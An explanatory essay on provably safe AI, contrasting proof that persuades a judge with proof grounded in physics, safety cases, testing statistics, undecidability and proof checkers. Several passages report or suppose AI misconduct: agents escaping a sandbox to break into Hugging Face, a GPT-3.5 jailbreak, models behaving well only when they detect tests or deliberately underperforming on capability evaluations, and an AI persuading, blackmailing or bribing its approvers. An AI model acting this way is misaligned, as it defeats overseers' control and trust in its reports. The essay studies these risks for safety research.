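# Provably safe AI: proof that persuades a judge and proof grounded in physical law

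## What the distinction says and where it comes from

Provably safe AI is a research programme whose supporters want powerful AI systems to run only with a proof that they cannot cause certain defined harms. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk of a few minutes from December 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark separated two meanings of "proof". He set aside what he called the weak sense, "persuading some judge", and asked for a strong one, "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics". He reasoned that an AI cannot break those laws, however clever it becomes.

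Tegmark was speaking in New Orleans, at a two-day workshop on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to. The research organisation FAR AI hosted it just before NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, counted 149 participants from AI companies, universities, non-profits and government agencies. The computer scientist Zico Kolter showed live there how to get GPT-3.5, then a widely used language model, to bypass its safety training on hot-wiring a car. Tegmark's audience knew that existing safeguards work most of the time, but not always.

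Tegmark drew an earlier version of this contrast in *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which he and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who also trained as a physicist, had written three months before the talk. The paper describes devices that would comply with their rules "not by fear of sanctions from a court" but because a violation is physically impossible. The court in the paper punishes people after the event, whereas the judge in the talk hears an argument beforehand and decides whether to believe it. In both cases safety depends on a human decision, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to remove that dependence.

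### The proposal in outline

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the making of a trustworthy program into four jobs: discovering the algorithms and knowledge the task needs, writing the specification (the precise statement of what the program must or must not do), writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Machine learning already beats people at discovery for many tasks, and they expect AI to take over the code and the proof as well. They want people to keep the specification, with AI helping to catch omissions. People also keep the proof checker, a program that tests each step of a proposed proof and accepts or rejects the whole.

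Tegmark argues that people could rely on a proof about code even if both were far too long for anyone to read, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for Metamath, a language for writing formal mathematics, takes 350 lines of Python by his count. A user would have to understand only the specification and the checker. If the checker is correct, it would not matter whether the AI that wrote the proof was deceptive or hostile.

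More controversially, as they admit, Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the programs people finally deploy will not be neural networks, because they find the insides of language models too messy to verify. A neural network would learn the task, and then either it would write out what it had learned as ordinary code, or a second AI would study the network and extract the algorithm.

Tegmark showed one small example of the extraction route, from work with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated procedure turned what the network had learned into Python code. They then moved the code into Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and proved that it correctly adds any numbers, including those absent from the training data. This is a real proof, but it covers only the algorithm and not the chip that runs it, so it is not yet a proof in the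 strong sense introduced at the start of the talk.

Progress since then has mostly been in proofs about software. In a follow-up talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) called the scheme "vericoding" and reported that AI systems could produce both code and a valid proof from a human-written specification 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in the programming language Rust and 27% in Lean, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. When the code already existed and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Failed proofs do little harm, since a sound checker rejects them. These figures show that proofs about software are becoming easier to produce, but a physical guarantee requires more than such proofs.

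Tegmark ended the 2023 talk with a policy that asked for less than proof that harm is impossible. He said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least". A quantitative guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of harm, derived under stated assumptions. He compared the rule to the ban on selling drugs with no figures for their side effects. The comparison fits poorly with his own distinction, because a drug company gets approval by convincing experts at a regulator, which is proof in the weak sense. Tegmark and Omohundro use the same comparison in their paper, but the difference that matters to them is that enforcement for AI would be automatic, through hardware that cannot run code without a valid proof.

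The fallback has since become a research programme of its own. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, defines a wider family of approaches. In these, a verifier checks an AI system against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world, and may put a bound on the risk of a violation instead of proving that it will never happen.

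### Why the authors assume a cleverer adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro start from what security researchers call the security mindset. They ask what happens when someone is looking for a way to make a system fail, rather than how often a part fails by accident. Suppose a safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 harmful attempts. That may be enough against occasional accidents, but an attacker who can make 10,000 independent attempts will get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^10,000, which is more than 99.99%. A capable attacker will also study the safeguard and target its gaps instead of trying things at random. Tegmark therefore says that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary or a person using superintelligence.

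The argument assumes a very capable attacker. The two authors treat the skills of existing AI systems as a lower bound on those of future ones, and they expect every AGI to be able to break into computers as well as the best human hackers. They also don't think that careful companies can keep such systems out of the wrong hands. In *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast from October 2023, Omohundro repeated a report that somebody had stripped the safety protections from Meta's open model in one day, for $800. The only upper bound he could offer on what a future system could do was the laws of physics. Physics enters the argument because it is the one limit the authors are willing to rely on against an opponent whose abilities they cannot predict.

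In the same interview, Omohundro explains why he distrusts judges. He wants no human in the loop at the critical point, partly because people are slow and partly because an AI could persuade, threaten, blackmail or bribe anyone whose approval would unlock a dangerous machine. Whether this means that only proof in the strong sense will do depends on how much such proof can deliver.

### The vocabulary, with a lock

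One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of hardware that provably follows a rule is a lock that opens if and only if someone uses a correct key. A lock is simple enough to show what the technical terms mean.

A safety property is a statement that a defined bad event never happens during any run of a system. For the lock, it is that the bolt never draws back unless a correct key is in the cylinder. The other half of "if and only if", that a correct key always opens the lock, is not a safety property because it requires something good to happen. A lock welded shut would have the safety property even though no key could open it.

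The specification has to define its terms. If "correct key" means any piece of metal with the right cuts, a lock that opens for a burglar with a stolen key still meets the specification. The same problem arises with computers. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. They may be right, but an unauthorized person can hold valid credentials. They accept that a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct is much harder to specify, and they recommend starting with the easier ones.

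A model is a mathematical description of the system. Take a lock with five pins, each of which has to rise to one of six heights. In the model a key is a list of five heights, and the cylinder turns when all five are right. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model meets its specification, and in this case brute force would do it. There are 6^5, or 7,776, possible keys, and a program can go through them all and confirm that exactly one turns the cylinder. Somebody who had tried 7,000 wrong keys without opening the lock would have an impressive test record and still no proof. (Most software has far too many states to list, so its proofs have to reason about whole classes of states at once.)

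Burglars pick the lock instead of trying 7,776 keys. They put a little turning force on the cylinder, feel for the pin that binds, lift it until it sets, and move on to the next. This works because real pins sit in slightly loose holes, and the model has no looseness in it. The theorem about the keys is still true even though the lock can be picked.

The proof lacked a suitable adversary model, a statement of what its author assumes an attacker can know, touch and compute. The theorem covers an attacker who inserts keys, but not one who uses a pick or a drill, or who bribes a locksmith. In an online discussion of these proposals, Omohundro described the aim as designs for which "adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria". How strong the guarantee is depends largely on what is specified. The strong sense in Tegmark's talk requires the widest possible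 class, every attacker that obeys the laws of physics.

### Three notions inside the two senses

Tegmark contrasts two kinds of proof, but the lock example already involves three separate things: a buyer's trust in the lock, a theorem about its keys, and the behaviour of the metal.

A weak proof is an argument, backed by evidence, that persuades whoever is entitled to decide, such as a judge, a regulator or a company's board. Persuasion comes in degrees, from a leaning to near certainty, and contrary evidence or a more sceptical judge can undo it. A weak proof can still be careful. Engineers rely on a disciplined form of it, the safety case, where a failure would kill people.

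Mathematical proof is about symbols. It is a finite derivation of a statement from stated axioms, and anyone who accepts the axioms and the rules has to accept the result. A derivation is either valid or invalid, and one invalid step makes it invalid. Its validity does not depend on anyone's standing or eloquence, so a program can check it.

An event is physically impossible if the laws of nature exclude it, whether or not anyone accepts that they do. A single occurrence would refute the claim that it is impossible. The event is either excluded or not, so the only matter of degree is how confident we are that we have the laws right and have applied them to the right object.

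A proof about a mathematical model is easily mistaken for a proof about the physical machine, and some critics think the whole programme makes this mistake. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the demand for proof, which its writers think nobody could meet even in principle. They reject it even though they expect superintelligence built with present knowledge to kill everyone. They cite Einstein's 1921 remark that the laws of mathematics are not certain so far as they refer to reality, and do not refer to reality so far as they are certain.

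Their example is an attack called Rowhammer. A proof based on a computer's circuit diagram and the textbook behaviour of transistors might show that no program can change a certain memory cell. But a program that rapidly rewrites the cells on either side can disturb the protected cell electromagnetically and change it anyway, because the proof holds only for ideal transistors, not the real ones in the computer. Omohundro cites the same attack but concludes that the model should have included the chip's electrodynamics. The two sides disagree about whether a deeper model can close such gaps for good, or only until somebody finds the next one.

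A strong proof demonstrates that the harm cannot happen, given the laws of physics and the way the system is built. It therefore needs both a theorem about a model and good grounds for thinking that the real machine can do nothing relevant to safety that the model cannot. Those grounds come from measurement and inspection, and somebody has to find them convincing, so the judge whom Tegmark wanted to do without may still be needed.

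The distinction raises the questions of what each kind of proof establishes about a machine, and whether any safety property of an AI system in use today can meet the strong standard, whether that property concerns the chips, the barriers around the system or the model's answers.

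## Weak proof as an argument that convinces a decision-maker

Courts decide cases on weak proof, so they need a rule for inconclusive evidence. Under that rule, the side with the burden of proof loses if the judge cannot decide who is right. If a woman sues a company for injuring her, she carries the burden. Lord Hoffmann, an English judge, explained in a 2008 child-protection case that a court has to treat a disputed fact as either true or false, and cannot find that something might have happened.

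The standard of proof is how convinced the judge has to be. Most civil claims need only be proved on the balance of probabilities. In a 1947 war pension case, Lord Denning said that a civil claimant wins if the tribunal thinks the claim more probable than not, and loses if the probabilities are equal. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Denning took this to mean a high degree of probability but not certainty, so a remote possibility of innocence does not prevent a conviction.

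The standards differ because some mistakes do more harm than others. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the harm from acting on it if it is false, and B the harm from not acting on it if it is true. The expected harm is (1 − p)A from acting and pB from not acting, so acting is better when p is greater than A/(A + B). If the harms are equal, the threshold is one half, which is the balance of probabilities. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and his ratio puts the threshold for conviction at 10/11, or about 91%. (Courts avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt.) If the claim is that an AI model is safe to release, and releasing a dangerous model would do a million times as much harm as shelving a safe one, p has to exceed about 0.999999. The methods of a trial seem unlikely to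 support that much confidence.

Who bears the burden of proof matters as much as the standard of proof. When there is too little evidence to settle whether a model is safe, a company can release it if others have to show that it is dangerous, but must wait if the company has to show that it is safe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the burden on the developer in hypothetical safety arguments it sketched in 2024. It imagined a model whose developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it was deliberately doing badly on tests of its abilities. The developers had to argue that the model was safe, even though it might have been harmless.

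Courts seldom have to rule on what engineers mean by proof. For example, a lawsuit over VIPER, a British chip that its sellers called mathematically verified, ended before a hearing. Engineers have developed their own form of argument.

### The safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to AI, arguing that companies that build the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

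A safety claim includes the context in which the system will be used. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long, a doctoral student among the safety engineers at the University of York, describes how designers usually set that context. They first draw a boundary around the system, normally around the parts they control. Too narrow a boundary leaves some risks unaddressed, while too wide a boundary makes the designers answer for things they cannot influence. They then state the conditions in which the system will operate. Long adds that they usually consider harm from intended use but not from adversarial use, which is a serious omission for AI because attackers are one of the main concerns.

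A safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something people have observed or measured, and an argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. A defeater is a reason to think the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence, though genuine, does not support the claim.

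A company that wants to sell access to a model that can find security holes in software might make the following short safety case. The monitoring claim in step 2 comes from a published safety case about cyber misuse, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines. The rest of the example is invented.

1. The top claim is that nobody will be able to use the model in a new kind of cyberattack for more than a day.
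2. The company divides this into two smaller claims: that its monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day", and that it can cut off an attacker's access as soon as it detects the attack.
3. The argument is that if both smaller claims are true, the top claim follows by logic. Any doubt must therefore be about one of the smaller claims.
4. As evidence for the monitoring claim, the company hires security testers to attempt 200 attacks, and the monitoring catches every one within a day. As evidence for the other claim, engineers measure how long it takes to suspend an account.
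5. A reviewer then offers a defeater. Every tester used a single account, but a real attacker could divide the work among fifty accounts so that none of them looked suspicious.

The reviewer's defeater is an undercutting one. The monitoring caught 200 attacks, but that may be weak evidence that it would catch an attack spread over many accounts. Discovering an attack that had already gone on for a week would rebut the claim outright.

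The company has three options. It can defeat the defeater, for instance by repeating the exercise with many accounts per tester. It can mitigate the problem, perhaps by checking the identity of everyone who opens an account. Or it can call the problem a residual doubt, a risk that somebody has to accept before the model goes on sale. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats the whole case as a failure if the doubt is significant and the company can neither remove nor reduce it. In the published case it examines, the writers identified a defeater but did not say which of these outcomes would apply to it.

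### Who plays the judge

A safety case needs a reader with the authority to reject it. For frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time), that reader is usually a colleague of the people who wrote it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. That September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It said the documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, but called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new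 and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that under the guidelines, a safety case should describe practices such as penalizing models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, attacking the company's own sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to find gaps, keeping records that nobody can alter, and monitoring runs live with the ability to pause them automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company already prepares safety cases before certain runs that it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly, according to Business Today in *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

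In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions reach either body. OpenAI both writes the case and judges it, although Altman has suggested independent auditors as one way to raise confidence.

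Anthropic is in a similar position. It publishes risk assessments in its system cards, the long reports that accompany its models. These assessments serve partly as safety cases, since they present test results and argue from them that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic makes that judgement itself, and it has normally decided to release the model before outsiders can read the card and criticize the reasoning.

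The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has promoted safety cases but does not claim the power to reject one. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and two colleagues at the institute, argues that the method can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers and can support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort.

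Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits. Its AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315) closely resembles laws in California and New York except for its provisions on audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to carry out "an independent audit of compliance". LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), says that developers must publish a framework covering matters such as assessing catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the dangers of using their own models internally. Before the bill became law, MS Law Group explained in *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* that auditors would check whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps.

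This gives the auditor a narrower question than a safety case does. A developer with an undemanding framework could follow it faithfully and get a good report without the auditor having found that the model is safe. The developer also chooses the auditor, unlike a litigant, who cannot choose the judge.

A stricter arrangement would let outside auditors stop a company's work until it answered their objections. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues against relying on this arrangement. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects auditors, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, to fall back on unprincipled judgements, so companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". OpenAI's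 admission about rigour gives some support to his premise, but his conclusion also depends on auditors being lenient. If nobody can make a compelling case, an auditor who kept the burden of proof on the company would have to refuse every model capable enough to be dangerous.

### How much a clean test record proves

We can calculate how strongly the 200 attacks in the example above support a claim about all attacks. Suppose that the monitoring misses each attack with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a miss is then (1 − p)^n. We can rule out any value of p that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

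For 200 trials the bound is 1.5%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that its monitoring misses at most 1.5% of attacks like those it tried, but not that it detects all of them.

The same rule shows why testing cannot establish the reliability that some industries require. To support a claim of no more than one failure per billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure. One machine would take roughly 340,000 years, and 10,000 machines running side by side would still take 34 years.

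Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion about aircraft and other systems on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, and a tester with ten copies would wait 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli also examined a common shortcut, in which engineers fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. They applied it to data on six real programs, where finding just the last bug the engineers needed to remove would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The software engineer Bev Littlewood agrees in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively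 modest".

AI companies can run tests much faster than aircraft makers can. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that receives inputs infrequently in real use if engineers can supply them much faster in tests. Three billion prompts without a failure would support a bound of one failure per billion prompts. But somebody would have to check all three billion answers, and a service that handles a billion prompts a day could meet that bound and still fail once a day.

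### Why an attacker breaks the statistics

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out as hardware does. For any input, the program is either right or wrong, and its failures look random only because its inputs vary. The failure rate p therefore depends on both the program and its inputs, and an attacker chooses the inputs.

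Suppose one prompt in a trillion makes a model reveal a dangerous secret. A company that tried three billion random prompts would have a 99.7% chance of missing it, and the company's bound of one failure per billion random prompts would be correct. But an attacker who worked out the prompt by studying the model could use it every time, and the model would fail 100% of the time. The attacker's attempts also wouldn't be independent, because the attacker would learn from each failed attempt and could repeat or sell a successful one.

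The model may also detect that it is in a test. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognize this. A model that behaved well only when it thought it was in a test would have a clean record however long the testing lasted, and that record would show nothing about its behaviour elsewhere.

OpenAI protects its models with several layers of safeguards, so that one layer can catch what another misses. If each of four layers failed once in a hundred attempts, all four would fail together once in 100 million attempts, provided their failures were independent. But an attacker will look specifically for whatever makes all the layers fail together. Failures can also coincide without an attacker. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on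 the same inputs much more often than independence predicted. Butler and Finelli add that rarer coincidences could stay hidden for a very long time. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

### Authors who want the answer to be yes

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss for the British government and published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk, which had been in the design for decades.

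Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards on its list open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. An independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, did not stop it. The safety case succeeded as a weak proof because it persuaded those entitled to decide, although its conclusion that the aircraft was safe was false.

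Nancy Leveson of MIT, a leading authority on accidents, believes that the format itself encourages this kind of failure. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it is not, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Her criticism applies especially to a company that judges its own model and loses money every month it delays the release.

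### Judges who can be persuaded

Even if the people who write a safety case are honest and careful, someone else could manipulate the judge. Omohundro raised the possibility that an AI would persuade whoever had to approve its actions to let it proceed. There is now good evidence about how well AI systems persuade people, but not yet about how well they persuade auditors.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, exchanged text messages with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the statement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with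 an AI about something non-political.

The AI systems shifted opinion by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people, and by 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 returned after eight hours of coaching and still lost by 4.1 points. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

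The effect extended to money in the last experiment, where participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and an AI system by 21.3%.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants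 felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

None of these participants was judging a safety case. They were members of the public with no special duty to be right, whereas an auditor may have weeks, colleagues and access to the original data. The AI's influence on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. But a judge could approve a dangerous model on the day of the conversation, before the influence had faded. Hackenburg and colleagues say that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, might try to influence people who audit AI systems, among others.

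The experiment suggests that, as a precaution, reviewers could take their evidence in writing, at their own pace, with someone to check each factual claim, and refuse to discuss the decision with the system under review. However, slowing the AI down only reduced its persuasiveness to that of some of the best debaters in the world.

### Making doubts part of the case

Defenders of safety cases reply that the remedy for a biased argument is organized opposition. In court, each side's lawyer attacks the other side's case, and a company can likewise assign a separate team to find flaws in its safety case. OpenAI already does something like this with its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes, reach the internet, or contact agents the company has isolated them from.

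Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built this opposition into a method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want the reasoning in a safety case to be deductive wherever possible, so that the top claim must be true if the statements beneath it are. To discourage free-form argument, they allow only five kinds of building block, each with strict conditions on its use. They also require a systematic search for defeaters, and the finished case must record each one and the response to it. They accept a claim only if it is indefeasible, meaning that the people making the case have looked hard enough for objections to be confident that no new information would change their minds.

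*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how this is supposed to reduce confirmation bias. Analysts write counterclaims, and even whole counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion, which is close to what Leveson asked for. The paper also proposes automating part of the review with a program that reasons about the logic of the case. Such a program could find a contradiction however persuasively the case was written, but it could not check whether the security testers in the example had tried the right attacks.

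The method would have made the Nimrod's safety case much harder to sign. Some engineers summarize the state of a case as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters raised and x is the number resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) calls this a Baconian probability, though it is not a probability in the ordinary sense. If the safety case's writers had treated each hazard on their list as a defeater, the figure would have been about 30|100, which would have made it clear that the work was unfinished. One weakness of a simple count is that it gives a doubt about an engine fire the same weight as a doubt about a cabin light. Another is that a team that hardly looked for defeaters could report a perfect 3|3.

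Assurance 2.0 allows some doubts to remain after every effort to resolve them, but somebody must explicitly accept these before the case is complete. This is slightly weaker than leaving no known doubt, which is how the method is sometimes described. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how much doubt is too much, and leave practitioners to propose one for each system. At the company selling its cyber model, someone has to decide whether to accept the risk of an attacker with fifty accounts.

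## Mathematical proof and the program that checks it

A single successful attack would prove that an attacker can get past the monitoring of the company with the cyber model. The company could test for years without proving that no attacker can, because the proof would have to cover every input anyone could supply and every step the program could take afterwards.

Logicians would call "an exploit exists" a Σ₁ (sigma-one) statement, which is true if some candidate passes a check that a computer is sure to finish. Here a candidate is an input and a number of steps, and the check is to run the program on that input for that many steps and look for the bad event. "No exploit exists" is a Π₁ (pi-one) statement, which is true if every candidate fails the check. A true Σ₁ statement has a witness, in this case an exploit that any doubter can run, but a true Π₁ statement has none, because one harmless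 input does not show that the others are harmless.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses these labels to compare two events at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face by proposing attacks, running them and keeping the ones that worked. In October, OpenAI published about 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs written for Lean's checker. Both times, a model made guesses and a program tested each one. Mathematicians want to know that a proof exists, so one success is enough, and a failed search wastes only computing time. OpenAI, however, wanted to know that no way out of the sandbox existed. It had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out by chaining vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

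### What undecidability rules out

A program may still have a hole even if an AI that has studied every known exploit looks for one and finds none. A theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 shows why such a search cannot close this gap as a general method.

No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If one existed, we could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". The procedure would then be wrong about that program. (Turing's own version was about the equivalent problem of whether a machine would ever print a given symbol.) Problems that no procedure can answer correctly in every case are called undecidable.

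Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the undecidability of the halting problem to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). If a program harms nobody while it runs, adding a harmful instruction at the end produces a new program that does harm if and only if the original stops. A procedure that could tell, for every program, whether it would harm people could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

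Kang and Kim prove that clever guessing does not get around this. Their proof concerns a tool that takes a program, tries as many attacks as its budget allows, and reports either an exploit or "none found". Its reports of exploits are always right, because it has run them. If it wrongly cleared only finitely many unsafe programs, we could list them in a table and have the tool check the table first. The tool would then sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe, which is impossible. So the tool must wrongly clear infinitely many programs. The proof does not depend on how the tool chooses its attacks, so it applies both to a tool that tries every input in order and to a superintelligence, provided that a computer could carry out the method.

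This may sound worse than it is, because all of those infinitely many programs could be strange ones that nobody would ever run. The theorem does not give the probability that a strong search will miss a hole in a particular sandbox, and a failed attempt by a very able attacker is still good evidence of the weak kind. But the failure is not a proof unless somebody knows a limit on where the exploit could be, as with the lock, which had only 7,776 keys to try.

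Every real computer has finite memory. Kang and Kim point out that a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so in principle all of them could be checked. This is infeasible in practice, because even 300 bits give about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a laptop has billions of bits.

Alfonseca's theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a single procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe, but it does not rule out a proof that a particular program is safe. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no procedure can sort all mathematical statements into those with proofs and those without.

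### How a finite proof covers every run

The usual way to prove that a bad event never happens is to find an invariant, a property that the program has at every moment. Take a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step. We want to prove that it never reaches 7. The invariant is that the counter is even, and the proof has to establish three facts:

1. The counter is even at the start, because 0 is even.
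2. Every step preserves the property, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number.
3. The property excludes the bad event, because 7 is odd.

By induction, the counter is even after any number of steps, so it never reaches 7. The proof has three lines but covers infinitely many steps, because the same argument applies to every step.

Finding the invariant is the hard part. The property we want to prove, "the counter is not 7", can't serve as the invariant because it fails the second test: a counter at 5 satisfies it but reaches 7 one step later. The counter can never be at 5 either, but "not 7" doesn't rule that out. We need a stronger property that rules out every number from which the counter could get to 7, and evenness does so.

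The second test also has to cover every step the program can take, including rare ones. Suppose the display cannot show numbers above 254, and a design quirk sends the counter from 254 to 1, then to 3, 5 and 7. A tester who watched the first 127 steps would see only even numbers and miss the bad event at step 131. Anyone trying to prove the second fact would have to ask what happens at 254, and would find the fault without running the counter.

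Real software needs many invariants, and they are much harder to find than "the counter is even". Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced in 2009 that they had verified seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines.

Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware avoids undecidability because it only checks the proof that comes with a program and does not have to determine whether the program is safe. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wrote the program, much as a court puts it on the claimant.

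The drawback is that the hardware will also reject some safe programs. One example involves the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem nearly a century old. It concerns sequences that start with any positive whole number, where each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by one. According to the conjecture, every such sequence eventually reaches 1. A program could search for a number whose sequence returns to it without passing through 1, and wipe the computer's disk if it finds one. The program is probably safe, because people have tested a vast range of numbers without finding such a loop. But nobody knows how to prove that no such loop exists, so nobody can supply the proof the hardware requires. Some safe programs can't be proved safe from a given set of axioms.

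Refusing to run that program is a small loss because nobody needs it, but refusing useful systems would be a much larger one. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system containing an AI agent so that its safety is proved before anyone deploys it, instead of building it first and looking for a proof later, as AI companies currently do.

### Why checking is easier than finding

If a proof has 20 steps and a mathematician could make any of ten moves at each step, there are 10^20 sequences to search. A program given the right sequence only has to check 20 steps.

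Metamath, the language whose checker takes 350 lines of Python by Tegmark's count, makes each test about as simple as it can be, and none requires mathematical judgement. A Metamath proof is a list of labels, each naming an assumption, an axiom or an earlier theorem. The checker goes through the list and keeps a stack of statements. When it reaches an assumption, it adds it to the stack. When it reaches a theorem, it takes the statements the theorem requires off the stack, works out what each variable must stand for, and confirms that everything matches after substitution and that certain variables stay distinct. Then it adds the theorem's conclusion to the stack. The checker accepts the proof if the stack ends up holding only the statement to be proved.

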